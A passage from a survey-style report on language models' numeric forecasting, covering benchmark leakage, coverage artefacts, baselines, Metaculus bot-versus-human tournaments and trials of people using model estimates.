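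Even when cutoffs are correct, differences between them can complicate comparisons. October is easier to forecast for a model whose training data ends in June than for one whose data ends in January. Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models usually had better coverage than older ones from the same company, and more recent training data may explain part of that. Giving every model the same search tool reduces this advantage but may not remove it.

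Search can also leak later information, even when it is limited to old articles, because publishers update articles after the original date and search engines use newer information to rank results. For example, Yulia Svyrydenko became Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025, so a search today for June articles about possible candidates might put articles about her at the top. Chandak and colleagues avoided this by using fixed monthly copies of news sites and leaving out everything from the last month before a question resolved. Even with that limit, search improved accuracy by 9% to 18%.

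A question can also contain its own answer. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues' process selected did, even though the instructions prohibited it. Rewriting or rejecting questions fixed about 90% of these cases, and a search for the exact text of the answer caught the rest. An exact search works less well for numbers, because a question could say "nearly 118 million" when the answer is 117.6 million.

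A fixed set of questions also stops testing forecasting once models are trained on text that contains the answers. For QuantSightBench, that may be true of any model trained on text from after January 2026. Nobody seems to have published QuantSightBench results for models released since April 2026, and it would no longer test forecasting for many of them. Live tournaments avoid this problem by collecting forecasts before the outcome exists.

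### Why coverage falls for large answers

In QuantSightBench, coverage falls as the true answer gets larger. For most models it is above 80% when the answer is between 1 and 10 but below 65% when the answer exceeds 100,000. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have a poor sense of scale. But grouping questions by the true answer can produce such a drop even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

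A hypothetical forecaster answers 1,000 questions. The best guess is 100 for 700 of the questions, 1,000 for 260 and 10,000 for the other 40. Each 90% interval runs from a third of the best guess to three times that guess. The true value equals the best guess 90% of the time, is a tenth of the best guess 5% of the time and is ten times the best guess 5% of the time. The table counts the questions by best guess and true value.

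| Best guess | Truth is 100 or less | Truth is 1,000 | Truth is 10,000 or more | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 665 (630 hits) | 35 (no hits) | 0 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 13 (no hits) | 234 (all hits) | 13 (no hits) | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 2 (no hits) | 38 (36 hits) | 90% |
| Coverage | 93% | 86% | 71% | 90% |

Each row has 90% coverage, so the forecaster is as reliable on large quantities as on small ones. But coverage in the columns falls from 93% to 71%. The last column includes 13 questions on which the forecaster expected about 1,000 and the true value was ten times larger, so some answers are in the "large" group because they far exceeded the forecast.

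*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) explains the same effect with supermarket sales. If an item sold nothing on a given day, any forecast above zero was too high, so such items will always look overforecast. Tichy recommends grouping items by forecast instead of by actual sales. Items forecast to sell ten units, for example, should sell about ten on average.

Judging forecasters only on extreme outcomes can make a bad forecaster look best. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a forecaster who made the best use of the available information with one who added 2.5 to each of the first forecaster's predictions.

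| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Best use of the information | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Same forecast plus 2.5 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The published QuantSightBench figures don't show how much of the drop comes from grouping questions by their true answers. Some of it may be a real weakness. For instance, a model that answers in millions when the question asks for single units will miss in the group with the largest answers. Because the prompt asked for a median, Qin and Andriushchenko could check this with their existing data by grouping the questions by that median instead.

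The same caution applies to *Predictive Credit* (2026), which tests forecasts of experimental results in machine learning. On one set of experiments, the 80% intervals contained only 46% to 54% of all outcomes, so the forecasts were clearly overconfident. Coverage fell to 24–31% among outcomes of at least 0.01 in either direction, but at least part of this further drop comes from selecting outcomes by size.

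Grouping estimates by the true values probably also explains part of Fortuna and Bertalanič's finding that small models overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. It would explain why their correction pulled the estimates closer together, too.

### Naive baselines

A naive forecast repeats the last known value. It takes no skill, so a forecaster who can't beat it adds nothing. Qin and Andriushchenko don't report how well a naive forecast would do on their questions.

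Repeating the last known value would have been exactly right about the Air India crash. For silver, that value was the 2024 deficit of 148.9 million ounces, which is 27% above the benchmark's answer and 3.7 times the later figure of 40.3 million. Experts at the Silver Institute did only somewhat better. Their April projection was 2.9 times the later figure, and their November estimate, made with only weeks of the year left, was 2.4 times that figure.

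The deficit is hard to forecast because it is a small difference between two large totals, supply and demand. The April projection was off by 77 million ounces, which is only about 7% of a year's demand. If supply and demand each have a typical error of 3% and the errors are independent, the 90% interval around the projection runs from about 41 to 194 million ounces. A forecaster who considers only the deficit could easily give a much narrower range.

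A naive forecast can also have an interval. Given a long enough record, one can calculate the ratio of each value to the previous one, find the range that contains the middle 90% of those ratios, and multiply the last known value by both ends of that range. If future changes resemble past ones, coverage should be close to 90%, which is better than any of the eleven models achieved. But the naive intervals could be much wider than the models', so the interval score would be the fairer comparison.

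Other tests suggest that models don't always beat a simple rule. On Chuang and colleagues' questions about company figures, repeating the figure from about a year earlier was as accurate as most models. In one part of *Predictive Credit*, 109 of the 111 forecasts of whether a result would improve or worsen were for improvement. The 111 forecasts were right 58.6% of the time, compared with 57.7% for always predicting improvement.

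Some quantities have no previous value, such as the damages a court will award in a particular case. A reasonable baseline is the median award in similar cases, with the middle 90% of those awards as the interval.

### Regular series

Hourly electricity prices and monthly sales have long records, so a language model has to compete with statistical methods designed for them. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes several generations of these methods. The simplest after the naive forecast is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, such as last December's sales for this December. Methods such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing fit a few parameters to the past values of one series. Most of the top entries in the 2020 M5 forecasting competition relied on boosted decision trees, which can also use holidays, promotions and weather.

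The newest methods are time-series foundation models. Developers train these on many series, much as they train language models on text, and the models can then forecast a new series without further training. Researchers often compare them on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) lists three foundation models that beat every statistical and neural baseline in its comparison on that benchmark. Meyer and colleagues' own model, t0-beta, has a CRPS (a measure of error in probabilistic forecasts) 0.47 times that of the seasonal naive forecast on GIFT-Eval. On hourly electricity prices in Texas over 29 months, its average error was 38% lower than that of a forecast that repeated earlier prices. The company Macrocosm ran the Texas test independently, although two of its staff are among the paper's authors.

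Language models do worse than this when they see only past numbers. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) tested the recent models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 against the foundation model Chronos-2. The table shows each method's error relative to the seasonal naive forecast, so a figure above 1 means the method did worse than repeating last season's value.

| Method | Short range | Medium range | Long range | Overall |
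|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, past values | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, past values | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, past values | 0.97 | 1.33 | 1.21 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, past values and effects | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.57 |

Given only past values, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than the seasonal naive forecast overall, and Opus 4.8 did worse. Both did worse than every foundation model in the test.

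In the last row, where the prompt also included structured information about effects on the series, GPT-5.6 Sol's error fell by 41% and Opus 4.8's by 30%. Language models can evidently use such information to improve their forecasts. The improvement will carry over to real forecasts only if someone can supply the same information before the outcome, and knowing the size of an effect in advance is often the hardest part. The comparison with Chronos-2 is also uneven, because Chronos-2 can use other variables but had only past values in this table. Meyer and colleagues found that an earlier version of their own model, t0-alpha, improved when it received variables whose future values are known, such as planned promotions.

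Adding a language model to a forecasting system doesn't always make it more accurate. Xu et al. cite a study in which removing the language model from several systems built around one left accuracy the same or improved it. They conclude that current evidence doesn't establish that language models extrapolate numbers better than specialized models. Text should help most when it contains news that has not yet affected the numbers, such as a policy announcement or an early report of an outbreak.

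A language model can also use what it knows about the thing a series measures, such as that ice-cream sales rise in summer. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) replaces the names of variables with labels such as "target 1" before giving the data to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. This makes it harder for a model to recognize a series from its training data, but it removes much of what a language model could add to the forecast.

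Purpose-built models are also overconfident, though apparently less so. In *Pythia* (2026), 80% intervals from two sizes of a purpose-built model contained about 75% and 71% of the outcomes. Overconfidence is easy to correct in a regular series because new outcomes keep arriving. Adaptive conformal inference widens the next interval slightly after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) applied this method to three foundation models' forecasts of bike rentals, and their 80% intervals then contained 78% to 81% of the outcomes up to eight steps ahead. Someone who asks a model about a single court case has no such series of outcomes to correct it with.

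### Writing the forecast or calling a tool

When a quantity has a long, regular record and nothing unusual is happening, a language model should call a statistical tool instead of writing the forecast itself. The tool returns the same forecast each time and usually costs much less to run. The model can still find the data, check the units and notice changes in how the series was measured.

Language models are more useful when there is little historical data, when the quantity is a one-off, or when recent news makes the past a poor guide. Even then, starting from a baseline is better than producing a number from the text alone, because the baseline shows how much the news changed the forecast.

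Suppose a statistical model forecasts that a carmaker will sell 530,000 vehicles next quarter. The company then announces that a plant that builds a fifth of its vehicles will close for three of the quarter's thirteen weeks. Past sales don't reflect this closure, but a language model can calculate that it removes 1/5 × 3/13, or 4.6%, of production, and lower the forecast to about 506,000. The reduction should be smaller if dealers have unsold cars in stock. If the plant has already been closed for a month, recent sales may reflect the loss, so subtracting the full 4.6% would count part of it twice.

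## Comparing models with skilled human forecasters

The best evidence on how language models compare with skilled human forecasters comes from tournaments that Metaculus has run since 2024, in which bots compete with its Pro forecasters on the same questions. A bot is a program that fetches each question, searches for information, prompts one or more language models and submits a forecast automatically.

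### How the tournaments work

In the tournament that Metaculus ran from January to April 2026, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions whose outcomes nobody yet knew. One was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Another was the average US price of regular petrol in April, which turned out to be $4.103 a gallon.

Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions, which Metaculus drew at random from each week's list. They forecast in a private tournament so that the bots could not copy them. All participants submitted a full probability distribution for each numeric question.

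Metaculus then combined the ten Pros' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for ten bots. It took the median probability on yes-or-no questions and averaged the distributions on numeric ones. It chose the bots by ranking them on the questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot could not get onto the team through lucky forecasts on the shared questions.

For each question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores. A negative score means the Pros did better. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the outcome about 82% of the probability that the Pros gave it.

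### Scores from 2024 to 2026

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 (yes-or-no only) | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 (yes-or-no only) | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer result comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and its interval is calculated here from the published p-value of 0.935.

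Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in Q1 2025, so the lower scores that year don't necessarily mean the bots got worse. The improvement by spring 2026 is too large to be due to chance, but the further change in the summer could be.

In spring 2026, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, even though the average difference in score was near zero. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The Pros usually did slightly better, but many of the bots' wins were larger, which offset most of the Pros' lead.

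Metaculus also ranked the Pros and bots as individuals. Nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer. These rankings can exaggerate small differences. In the spring, the ninth Pro averaged 20.57 points a question and the highest-placed bot averaged 20.49. Metaculus ranked forecasters by total points, and the bot had missed five questions while the Pro had missed one.

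Pooling forecasts helped the bots only when the bots in the team were good. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team in the spring, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, according to Wilson.

### Results on numeric questions

The next table shows the bot team's average score for each type of question, with the number of questions in brackets.

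| Season | Yes-or-no | Multiple choice | Numeric | Rough 95% interval for numeric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | −9.8 (48) | −37.5 (24) | −8.7 (20) | −33 to 16 |
| Q2 2025 | −14.8 (55) | −32.9 (17) | −23.2 (21) | −42 to −4 |
| Spring 2026 | −2.5 (63) | −5.0 (9) | +3.5 (21) | −5 to 12 |

The scores come from Metaculus's reports on Q1 2025, Q2 2025 and spring 2026. Metaculus gives no intervals for the numeric scores because there are so few questions and the scores don't follow a bell curve.

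The intervals in the last column assume that numeric scores vary as much from question to question as all scores did that season. For spring 2026, the published interval for the overall average implies a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions, so the average of 21 questions has a standard error of about 4. The true intervals are probably wider, because two density curves can easily differ several-fold at one point.

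The bots were ahead of the Pros on numeric questions in spring 2026, but the lead was well within the range of chance. It totaled 73 points over 21 questions. Doubling the density at the true value on one question is worth 69 points, so a single good or bad question could account for nearly all of the lead. A few spiked "porcupine" distributions that Metaculus failed to notice could also have contributed to it.

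The Pros answered 27 numeric questions that season, but the +3.5 average covers only the 21 with a continuous range of answers. The overall score implies that the bots averaged about +1 on the other six. The bots led by about 3 points across all 27.

Metaculus writes on its benchmark page that the Pros' lead "tends to be larger on non-binary question types". This was based on tournaments up to Q2 2025, in which it was mainly true of multiple-choice questions. In Q1 2025, the Pros' lead was slightly smaller on numeric questions than on yes-or-no questions. In Q2 2025, it was 8 points larger on numeric questions, but the two groups had only 21 and 55 questions, so the difference could easily be chance.

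The pattern did not hold in spring 2026. The bots were about one point ahead of the Pros on numeric and multiple-choice questions together, but 2.5 points behind on yes-or-no questions. This difference could be chance too. There is no good evidence from any season that bots do worse against the Pros on numeric questions than on yes-or-no questions.

The improvement on numeric questions is better supported. The bots' score rose by 27 points between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, more than two and a half times its rough standard error. Measuring the remaining gap to within 3 points either way would take about 140 numeric questions if scores keep varying as much as they did in the spring. At 27 questions a season, that is about five seasons, and by then the bots would be using different models.

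A head-to-head score also does not show whether either team's intervals are calibrated. The bots could match the Pros even if both were overconfident, as all the models in QuantSightBench were. However, averaging ten distributions may have widened the bot team's intervals, which would reduce any overconfidence.

### How bots produce a numeric forecast

A numeric forecast on Metaculus is a probability curve rather than the single probability used for a yes-or-no question. Bot makers commonly ask the model for several percentiles and have a program draw a curve through them. Several prize winners from autumn 2025 told Metaculus that the numeric part of its free bot template, which many bot makers start from, was weak.

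One entrant in Q2 2025 told Metaculus that about 30% of the bot's individual runs on numeric and multiple-choice questions failed, compared with about 3% on yes-or-no questions. Usually the bot had made the basic mistake of giving percentiles in the wrong order. In one run, it gave 25.3 as the 90th percentile but 27.9 for a lower percentile.

#### Mean and standard deviation

One maker reported better results after asking the model for a mean and a standard deviation instead of percentiles. This avoids the problem of percentiles in the wrong order, and the program can turn the two numbers into a bell curve. For the petrol question, a mean of $4.00 and a standard deviation of $0.15 would give a 90% interval from about $3.75 to $4.25.

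Unlike percentiles, a bell curve can't express a belief that the price is more likely to jump than to collapse, because it is symmetric. Since such formats made little difference in OpenEstimate, the benefit for this bot may have come mainly from fewer failed runs.

#### Smoothing the curve

Suppose a model gives a 10th percentile of $3.80, a median of $4.00 and a 90th percentile of $4.40 for the petrol price. The simplest program spreads the probability evenly between neighbouring percentiles. It puts 40% of the probability into the 20 cents below $4.00 and 40% into the 40 cents above, so the density is twice as high just below $4.00 as just above it. The forecast would score 69 points more if the price turned out to be $3.99 than if it turned out to be $4.01, although there was no reason to distinguish between the two prices.

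The highest-placed open-source bot in spring 2026, nostreambot, avoids sudden jumps in the probability density by using a method called PCHIP, which the bot's maker took from an earlier winner's code. PCHIP draws a smooth cumulative curve through all the given percentiles, showing the probability that the quantity is below each value. The curve never turns downward, since a cumulative probability can't fall.

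Smoothing removes some luck from the score without adding information about petrol prices. It should raise the average score slightly if the forecaster's real belief has no such jumps.

#### Units and bounds

Nostreambot lost 80 points on one question because of a units mistake, according to Metaculus. By comparison, only 66 points separated the ninth and tenth bots over the whole spring 2026 tournament. Another bot maker told Metaculus in 2025 that confusing millions on a numeric question had caused their bot's biggest loss.

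A program can catch many of these errors by comparing the forecast with the last known value. If the two differ by a factor of about a thousand or a million, the units are probably wrong. Bot makers also find such mistakes by reading logs, which two-thirds of the autumn 2025 winners did.

Each numeric question also has a range, and on some questions the outcome can fall outside it, so the forecaster has to decide how much probability to put beyond each end. One team told Metaculus that a bug had left too little probability outside the range in Q1 2025 and had "cost us a lot". In Q2 2025, the prompt for Metaculus's own bots did not mention the range. Metaculus later changed the prompt to handle bounds better.

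#### How much these methods matter

The evidence for these methods comes mostly from individual makers' reports, and some of their advice conflicts. One maker recommended handling numeric and yes-or-no questions completely differently, while another said that using the same core for every question type had worked well.

Metaculus surveyed bot makers after the spring 2026 tournament and compared 33 features of their bots with the bots' scores. No feature had a statistically significant association with score after Metaculus corrected for multiple comparisons. Metaculus combined scores across all question types, so it would probably have missed a method that helps only with numeric questions.

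Few bots seem to have used the methods described earlier for Fermi problems. Of the ten prize winners who answered the Q1 2025 survey, three said their bot researched sub-questions, and none said their bot explicitly made Fermi estimates. In spring 2026, bots that researched sub-questions scored somewhat higher, but the difference could be due to chance.

Fixing bugs may explain part of the bots' improvement on numeric questions. Between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, the bot team's score rose by 12 points on yes-or-no questions, 28 on multiple choice and 27 on numeric questions. Better models should help with every type, while better handling of formats, units and bounds should help mainly with multiple-choice and numeric questions, the two newer types. The difference between 12 and 27 points is weak evidence at best, because it could be due to chance alone.

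### Limits of the comparison with Pros

Metaculus's system rejects the worst numeric forecasts, so they are never scored. For example, a question might have a range of 0 to 10 million and require answers in millions. If a bot centred a narrow probability curve on 3,000,000 instead of 3, the system would reject the forecast, and the bot team's average would leave that bot out unless it submitted a corrected forecast. Someone who asked a model the same question directly would receive the wrong number.

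The website also stops people from submitting forecasts that bad, but a person who sees the error can correct it. The effect on the Pro comparison is probably small, because Metaculus says the problem mainly affected its bots with weaker models, and the bot team consists of strong bots. The problem matters more to anyone using the result to estimate how often models make absurd errors.

The Pros had advantages too. In spring 2026 they had three days for each question and could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots worked separately and had 90 minutes, though a short limit probably matters less for a program than for a person. Those 90 minutes also came at the end of the Pros' three days, so the bots had access to the latest news.

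The Pros' scores therefore reflect ten people working together. Some told Metaculus in 2025 that learning to work as a team and borrowing each other's approaches had helped. They could also use AI tools for research, although those asked said that working together helped more. A close result between the teams doesn't show how the bots would compare with a single forecaster working on a question for an afternoon.

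The bot team is not typical of language models either, because its members are the best of a large field and their makers have often spent weeks on them. The winning bot in spring 2026 ran several kinds of research in parallel, read screenshots of the pages that would settle each question, combined several runs and checked its forecasts against the site's rules.

Metaculus's own bots are closer to what an ordinary user could set up. Each one searches for news, uses a fixed prompt of about 30 lines and combines five forecasts from one model. The best of them came second of 96 in Q2 2025. In spring 2026, the best, which used GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort, came 18th of 173, so the more elaborate systems have overtaken them.

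Metaculus ran these simple bots at both standard and high reasoning effort for eight models, and the high-effort version scored better every time. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points against the other simple bots at high effort and 4.6 at standard effort. Its coverage on QuantSightBench did not clearly improve with more reasoning, but coverage is only one part of a good forecast. The tournament scores cover all question types, so the benefit of more reasoning may not hold for numeric questions alone.

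All the questions in the spring tournament resolved by May 2026, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts several years ahead, such as the cost of a long building project. *Not So Fast*, an article from Good Judgment, a company that provides forecasts by top human forecasters, also points out that Metaculus's questions are short-term. It cites Metaculus's statement that Pros had beaten bots in every season "by a large margin", but that statement referred to the seasons up to Q2 2025 and is out of date given the 2026 results.

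### Why yes-or-no benchmarks can't settle the question

Other comparisons are more favourable to AI. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were about as accurate as superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on the institute's own benchmark. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions.

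Alexander also cites the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup in August 2026. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that enters bots in these contests. The Cup is less controlled than the Pro comparison because forecasters gain points by answering every question and updating often, which is easier for a program than for a person.

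ForecastBench can't show how well models forecast quantities, because all its questions are yes-or-no. Many are about numbers, and Metaculus says half come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. But a yes-or-no question about a number tests only the probability a model gives to that number landing above or below one threshold.

Suppose a share costs $100 today and the question is whether it will cost more in a month. Two forecasters both expect a price of about $100 and answer 50%, so they get the same score. If both use bell curves, one with a standard deviation of $5 and the other with $15, their 90% intervals are about $92 to $108 and $75 to $125. At most one of these intervals can be calibrated, and we can't tell which from their scores on this question.

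A yes-or-no question supplies the scale of the answer, so it can't expose a model that confuses thousands with millions. To test numeric forecasts with yes-or-no questions, a benchmark would need to ask about many thresholds for the same quantity, including some far from the current value. With enough thresholds, this would amount to scoring the whole distribution with the CRPS.

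## Using a model's estimate in human work

People who ask a model for a number usually combine it with their own judgment. This helps only if they can tell when the model's estimate is better than theirs.

### A trial with six numeric questions

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, had 991 online participants forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, in November 2023. Everyone had a chat assistant and decided how much to use it. Random assignment determined which of three assistants each person got:

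- GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster, for instance by starting from similar past cases
- the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore past cases
- DaVinci-003, an older and much weaker model, with instructions not to forecast at all

GPT-4-Turbo had no internet access, and its training data ended in April 2023.

Schoenegger and colleagues measured accuracy by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. They trimmed the most extreme 5% of errors at each end, then divided the rest by the standard deviation of the weak-assistant group's errors on the same question so that they could average across questions. The average error was 0.89 with the weak assistant, 0.68 with the good one and 0.64 with the biased one, which gives the reported gains of 24% and 28% over the weak assistant.

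The table shows the average error in each group. The last two columns show how far off the good and biased assistants were when the researchers asked them directly.

| Quantity | Weak | Good | Biased | Good, alone | Biased, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | −6% | +13% |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | +20% | +471% |
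| Bitcoin network's hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | −49% | +57% |
| Commercial flights in a day | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −4% | +46% |
| AI papers on a preprint site in a month | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | −55% | +322% |
| Roubles per US dollar | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | −15% | +70% |

The Bitcoin question had a large effect on the result. It asked for the network's computing speed in trillions of calculations per second, and many people answered far too low. Some may have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars. The median answer was five orders of magnitude higher in the group with the biased assistant, which did better only because its answers were larger. Without this question, the average error was 0.67 with the weak assistant, 0.40 with the good one and 0.47 with the biased one, so the good assistant's gain rose to 41% and the biased one's was 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues made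 this comparison only after seeing the data, so the evidence that both assistants beat the weak one is stronger than the evidence that good advice beat biased advice.

The biased assistant lowered the average error even though it was designed to mislead, but it raised the median error. On the five questions other than Bitcoin, the median error averaged 0.15 with the weak assistant, 0.11 with the good one and 0.28 with the biased one. The biased assistant probably gave people who had no idea of the scale a number in roughly the right range, which prevented their wildest answers.

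The comparison group in the trial had to use an assistant that would not help with the forecast, so the trial did not compare assisted people with people working alone. The two GPT-4-Turbo assistants were more capable than that assistant and were also willing to discuss numbers. Xu et al. point out that this design can't show what caused the gain. Schoenegger and colleagues found no significant difference in benefit between more and less skilled forecasters.

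### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Later trials are less encouraging, although few of them involve quantities. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Half then consulted ChatGPT, half talked to each other, and everyone forecast again. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts got worse. Discussion with peers made forecasts more cautious and more accurate. The study covered only one share over one month, so the result on accuracy depends heavily on what Nvidia's price happened to do, and optimistic forecasts would have done well if it had jumped. The increase in confidence is better evidence of a problem because it doesn't depend on the later price.

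Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a pilot with 30 live yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Some participants worked without AI, and others could use one of four models, of which GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro were the strongest. Afterwards, Ming sorted the AI users by how they had worked. The score is the average squared error of the probabilities, times 100. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 25.

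| Forecasters | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |

The 42 people with AI scored 13.6 on average, hardly better than people without it and much worse than the models alone. Those who went back and forth with the AI did best, but they also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so they might have done well anyway. Telling everyone to work that way may not produce the same result.

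Adding human judgment to a model's estimate may not help, even when the human is an expert. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* reports that combining the best human expert's predictions about new ventures with Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not improve on the model alone. By contrast, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports that people who managed stock with a language model's help did better than both people using standard optimization software and a fully automated system.

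In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026), small groups of sports fans forecast games with or without AI agents that joined the conversation. Groups with agents picked winners more accurately than the betting odds implied. Both kinds of groups did worse than the odds implied at predicting whether a game's total score would be above or below a given number. The researchers think the fans knew less about totals.

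A more accurate forecast can also lead to a decision with unwanted effects. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a bakery where AI support improved next-day sales forecasts and cut waste but also reduced sales. Perhaps its shops baked closer to expected demand and sold out more often. A baker who loses more from missing a sale than from wasting a loaf should bake more than the median forecast.

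These trials don't establish that a current model improves people's forecasts of quantities. The best direct evidence still comes from a 2023 model, which may have helped mainly by giving people a sense of scale.

### Revising an estimate after seeing the model's

People can anchor on a model's estimate even when it is poor. In *To Rely or Not to Rely*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked about 400 people how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar. The participants then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had chosen advice that ranged from far too low to far too high.

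People's average error was 45.7% before they saw the model's advice and 47.0% after. If they had always kept the more accurate of the two estimates, it would have been 29.0%. When the two estimates didn't already roughly agree, people moved towards the model's about 80% of the time and adopted it almost exactly about a third of the time. The trial shows that people chose badly between their own estimate and the model's, but it doesn't show how useful GPT-4o is, because the researchers deliberately mixed good and bad advice.

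Bo and colleagues also tried showing the model's working but hiding its final figure, so that people had to do the last calculation themselves. People resisted bad advice better, but they also ignored more good advice. A disclaimer made people move less toward the model's answer but did not improve their choices on this task.

Experts also change their estimates when they see one from an AI program. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI program's estimate on screen. The program was an image-based cell detector, not a language model. The experts' average error fell from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points, although practice may explain part of this because the round with AI always came second.

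In a statistical model of the experts' final estimates, their earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the program's had 0.44, so the experts moved nearly halfway towards the program's estimates. Moving that far is sensible when two independent estimates are of similar quality. But the experts also moved towards the program's poor estimates, though less strongly.

This matters most when a decision depends on a threshold. A common DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts moved their estimate across that threshold to match the program's, which made 38 correct judgments wrong and 29 wrong ones correct. Their estimates still became more accurate on average. Under a ten-second limit, the weight they gave the program's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

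Anchoring on a shared source can also weaken a group's judgment. If ten colleagues each consult the same model before a meeting, their agreement comes partly from the model and is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* warns of this kind of private, repeated influence. Schoenegger and colleagues did not find consistent harm to pooled forecasts, but the direction of their result depended on whether they included the Bitcoin question.

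### Confidence from length and tone

A model's explanation is a poor guide to whether people should trust its estimate. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

Given one correct answer and one wrong one, people were more confident in the correct one only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct one 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

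Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers without making them better at spotting errors. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People also trusted an answer less when it began "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers' reliability better. Their own answers did not become more accurate, probably because most of them lacked the knowledge to improve on a doubtful answer.

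These were multiple-choice and trivia questions, but the risk is probably similar for numerical estimates. A page of fluent working can make an estimate look reliable even when one of its inputs is wrong.

### Estimates as editable programs

A model's working is more useful when a person can change it and see how the answer changes. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) makes Squiggle, a small programming language for calculations with uncertain numbers. A user can write a share as "0.05 to 0.2", and the program carries that uncertainty through to the answer. With Squiggle AI, the user describes a question in words and a language model writes the program.

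In February 2025, QURI's *$300 Fermi Model Competition* invited people to make interesting estimates, preferably with AI. One entrant estimated how many person-years of AI research had been done so far. A handwritten Squiggle program gave a range of 380,000 to 6.3 million, with a mean of 1.5 million. The entrant then had Squiggle AI add different growth rates for the "AI winters", when the field shrank, and reduce the uncertainty about the number of researchers in the early years and near the present. The new range was about 150,000 to 5.4 million, with a mean of 1.7 million. The mean changed little, but the lower bound fell by more than half.

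Inspection can also reveal that a calculation does almost no work. Another entrant asked how many lives a year people in the West would save by giving 10% of their income to highly effective charities. The formula was

lives saved = *L* × (1 − e^(−*D*/*S*))

Here *D* is the $4 trillion donated each year, *S* is the scale on which returns diminish, set at $100 billion, and *L* is the maximum number of lives that charities could save. Since *D*/*S* is 40, the part in brackets is almost exactly 1, and the answer is *L*, which the entrant guessed was 12 million. Halving the donations would leave the answer unchanged, but someone who saw only "12 million lives" might assume that the $4 trillion had determined it.

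Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the entries, with 40% of the score for surprise and 20% each for relevance, robustness and quality. The competition did not test accuracy. The winning entry estimated that climate migration could produce nearly 300,000 extra patents worth about $148 billion over 30 years. It won only after a participant, who was able to inspect QURI's scoring program, found an error in it and QURI recalculated the results.

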